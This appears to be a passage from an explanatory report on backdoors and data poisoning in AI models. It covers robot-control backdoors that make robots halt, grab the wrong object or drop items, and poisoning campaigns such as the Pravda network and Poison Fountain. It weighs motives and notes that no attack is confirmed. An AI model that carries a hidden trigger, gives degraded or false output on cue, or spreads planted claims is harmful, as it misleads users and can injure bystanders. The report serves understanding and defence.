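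The measure slightly exaggerates the attack's reliability because it counts every failure to escape as a success for the attacker, and 11% of robots failed even without the trigger. The researchers also did not test a controller without the hidden rule, so the results do not show whether the rule worsened normal operation. Neither problem could explain the large difference between the two conditions.

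A backdoor meant to make a robot hit something might succeed less often than one meant to make it stop. The model could refuse an instruction to hit something, and a real robot may have a separate system that prevents collisions. That system would be unlikely to block a stop, which is an ordinary command.

A stop is not always the safer result, though. A robot that halts in an empty room wastes a few minutes, but a vehicle that halts on a motorway may cause a crash. A collision with a wall may damage only the robot, while one in a crowded corridor may injure people. The severity of a denial-of-service attack therefore depends heavily on what the model controls.

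*TMT* (2026) illustrates three backdoors in models that turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. In each simulation, the robot had to put two food containers in a basket. With BadVLA, it moved away from the objects and did not finish the task. With GoBA, it picked up and carried a different object. With DropVLA, it approached an object correctly, but its gripper opened at the wrong time.

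These failures resemble those of language models. BadVLA causes a loss of service, while GoBA causes something like a fluent wrong answer, because the robot moves competently towards the wrong goal. The harm from DropVLA depends on what the gripper drops, since a tin of soup would do little harm but a container of acid could do a great deal.

Robot backdoors also work outside simulations. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) reports that a few poisoned samples were enough to plant a backdoor that disabled a robot in a real pick-and-place task.

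An operator can reduce the harm from a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Microsoft's advice on Lazarus includes giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in an isolated environment, and requiring a person to approve risky actions. An agent that cannot delete files or send data to outside addresses will do less damage, whatever triggers the backdoor. These controls do not help a person who reads a false answer and acts on it. The nearest equivalent for false answers is to require an independent check before an important decision.

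### Why somebody would plant a degrading backdoor

Sabotage is the most obvious motive. A competitor, a hostile state or an angry employee might want a model to fail, and a trigger would let them choose when. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, fired an intern for allegedly having "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). It later sued him for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million US dollars) in damages, claiming that he had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). ByteDance said that the tampering affected a research project but no official projects, and the reports do not mention a backdoor.

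An attacker seeking commercial gain would more likely plant a claim than make the whole model worse. A company could make a model recommend its product or disparage a rival's. Advertising can enter a model's weights even without a backdoor. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab gave Llama 3.1 405B the beginnings of texts they suspected were in its training data. The model completed phone numbers and addresses from announcements that a group of public-relations firms had distributed. This does not show that the advertisers had AI models in mind.

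A publisher might want to stop AI tools from using its copyrighted pages. Many tools search the web and put the pages they find in the model's prompt. If the publisher had managed to plant a backdoor, it could put the trigger in its pages, and any affected model that retrieved one would refuse to answer or produce gibberish. Unlike most attackers, the publisher would benefit from being noticed, because the tool's operator might then stop retrieving its pages. The motive is plausible, but there seems to be no documented example of such a backdoor.

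Artists already use a related defence against training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes Nightshade, a tool that subtly changes images so that AI systems have more trouble learning from them. It affects models that train on the images but does not stop AI tools from retrieving them.

Others want to make AI models worse in general. TechRadar reports that some members of a growing movement want to flood the internet with misleading material, hoping future models will learn from it. One such project, Poison Fountain, began in January 2026. Futurism says it gives website owners links to poisoned data, which they can hide in their pages. The data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs.

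Poison Fountain's organisers call machine intelligence a threat to humanity on their website and say they want to damage it. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) also describes a milder aim of drawing attention to the weaknesses of AI systems. Neither aim requires a trigger. People who want to make a model less useful to everybody have no reason to limit the damage to certain prompts, so they use triggerless poisoning.

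The damage from a protest against the largest AI companies could also fall more heavily on others, such as a hospital's patients. TechRadar notes that large AI companies filter their data, while specialised models used by hospitals, banks and government agencies often have narrower datasets and fewer checks. DFRLab similarly considers smaller developers and makers of open models more exposed, because they rely more on public data and are less likely to control its quality strictly.

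### Attempts and confirmed effects

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker planting a degrading or hallucination backdoor in a deployed model. To confirm one, an investigator would have to show that somebody planted it deliberately, that it changed the model's behaviour, and that the change depended on a trigger.

DeepSeek-R1 comes closest, but there is no evidence that anyone made its code less secure on purpose. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes CrowdStrike's suggestion that the flaws may come from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow subject unexpectedly makes it behave badly on others. Grok 4's reported phrase also worked as a trigger, but it released harmful content instead of degrading the answers, and nobody has shown that an attacker planted it.

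Propaganda provides better evidence of deliberate attempts. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found in 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's narratives a third of the time. The Alliance attributes this to training data, but a chatbot that searches the web could have found the same claims there. The difference matters because an operator can block a website from search results much more easily than it can remove the site's influence from a trained model.

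DFRLab looked for the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive contained 37 of the network's English-language pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, equal to about 0.002% of the number of pages in a single monthly crawl. Even at that small share, the articles could still be harmful, since Alber and colleagues found that models gave more harmful medical answers when misinformation made up 0.001% of their training data.

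DFRLab says the network almost certainly wants to influence language models, and predicts that the network will succeed. But DFRLab could not test the effect on Llama 3.1, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. It did get the model to reproduce, almost word for word, an older article by the Russian state broadcaster RT with a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine. This shows that the model had memorised the article, but not that it would make the claim in answer to an ordinary question, or that RT wrote the article to influence AI.

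The model did not necessarily memorize text that was in the archive. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a website belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta, which trained the model, may have filtered them out. Common Crawl missed the text of many pages from a Chinese operation because it appeared only after a browser ran a script, which Common Crawl's software does not do. Publishing poisoned text is therefore only an attempt to poison a model, and the number of pages does not measure the effect.

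A falsehood that a chatbot finds through a web search can also be mistaken for the result of poisoned training. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Schneier quotes a technology journalist who published an invented ranking of journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Developers do not normally retrain and release models that quickly, so the chatbots probably found the page by searching the web, and the models themselves were probably unchanged.

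Nobody knows how many websites have joined Poison Fountain or whether its data has affected any model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that Poison Fountain's text can pass one common quality filter, but a developer may use several others.

Security companies sometimes present weaker evidence as proof of a real threat. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* says the danger is "no longer theoretical" and mentions malware that researchers found in May 2026 in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face. Such malware is ordinary malicious software, not a behaviour that a model has learned, although an attacker could distribute a backdoored model in the same way. Vectra's other example, the medical poisoning study, was a laboratory experiment. The company also checked surveys and analysts' reports and found no figure for how often data poisoning happens.

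Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus either. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, who thinks the research justifies preparation but its "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attacks have not happened. In an essay on attacks against AI systems, Banerjee points out that the most successful sabotage may never become public, because attackers have no reason to reveal it and victims are reluctant to admit it. Sabotage that produces falsehoods is more likely to stay hidden than sabotage that produces gibberish. If a popular model had started producing nonsense whenever a common topic came up, many users would have complained publicly, but a model could have given bad advice on the same topic for months without anyone suspecting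 an attack.
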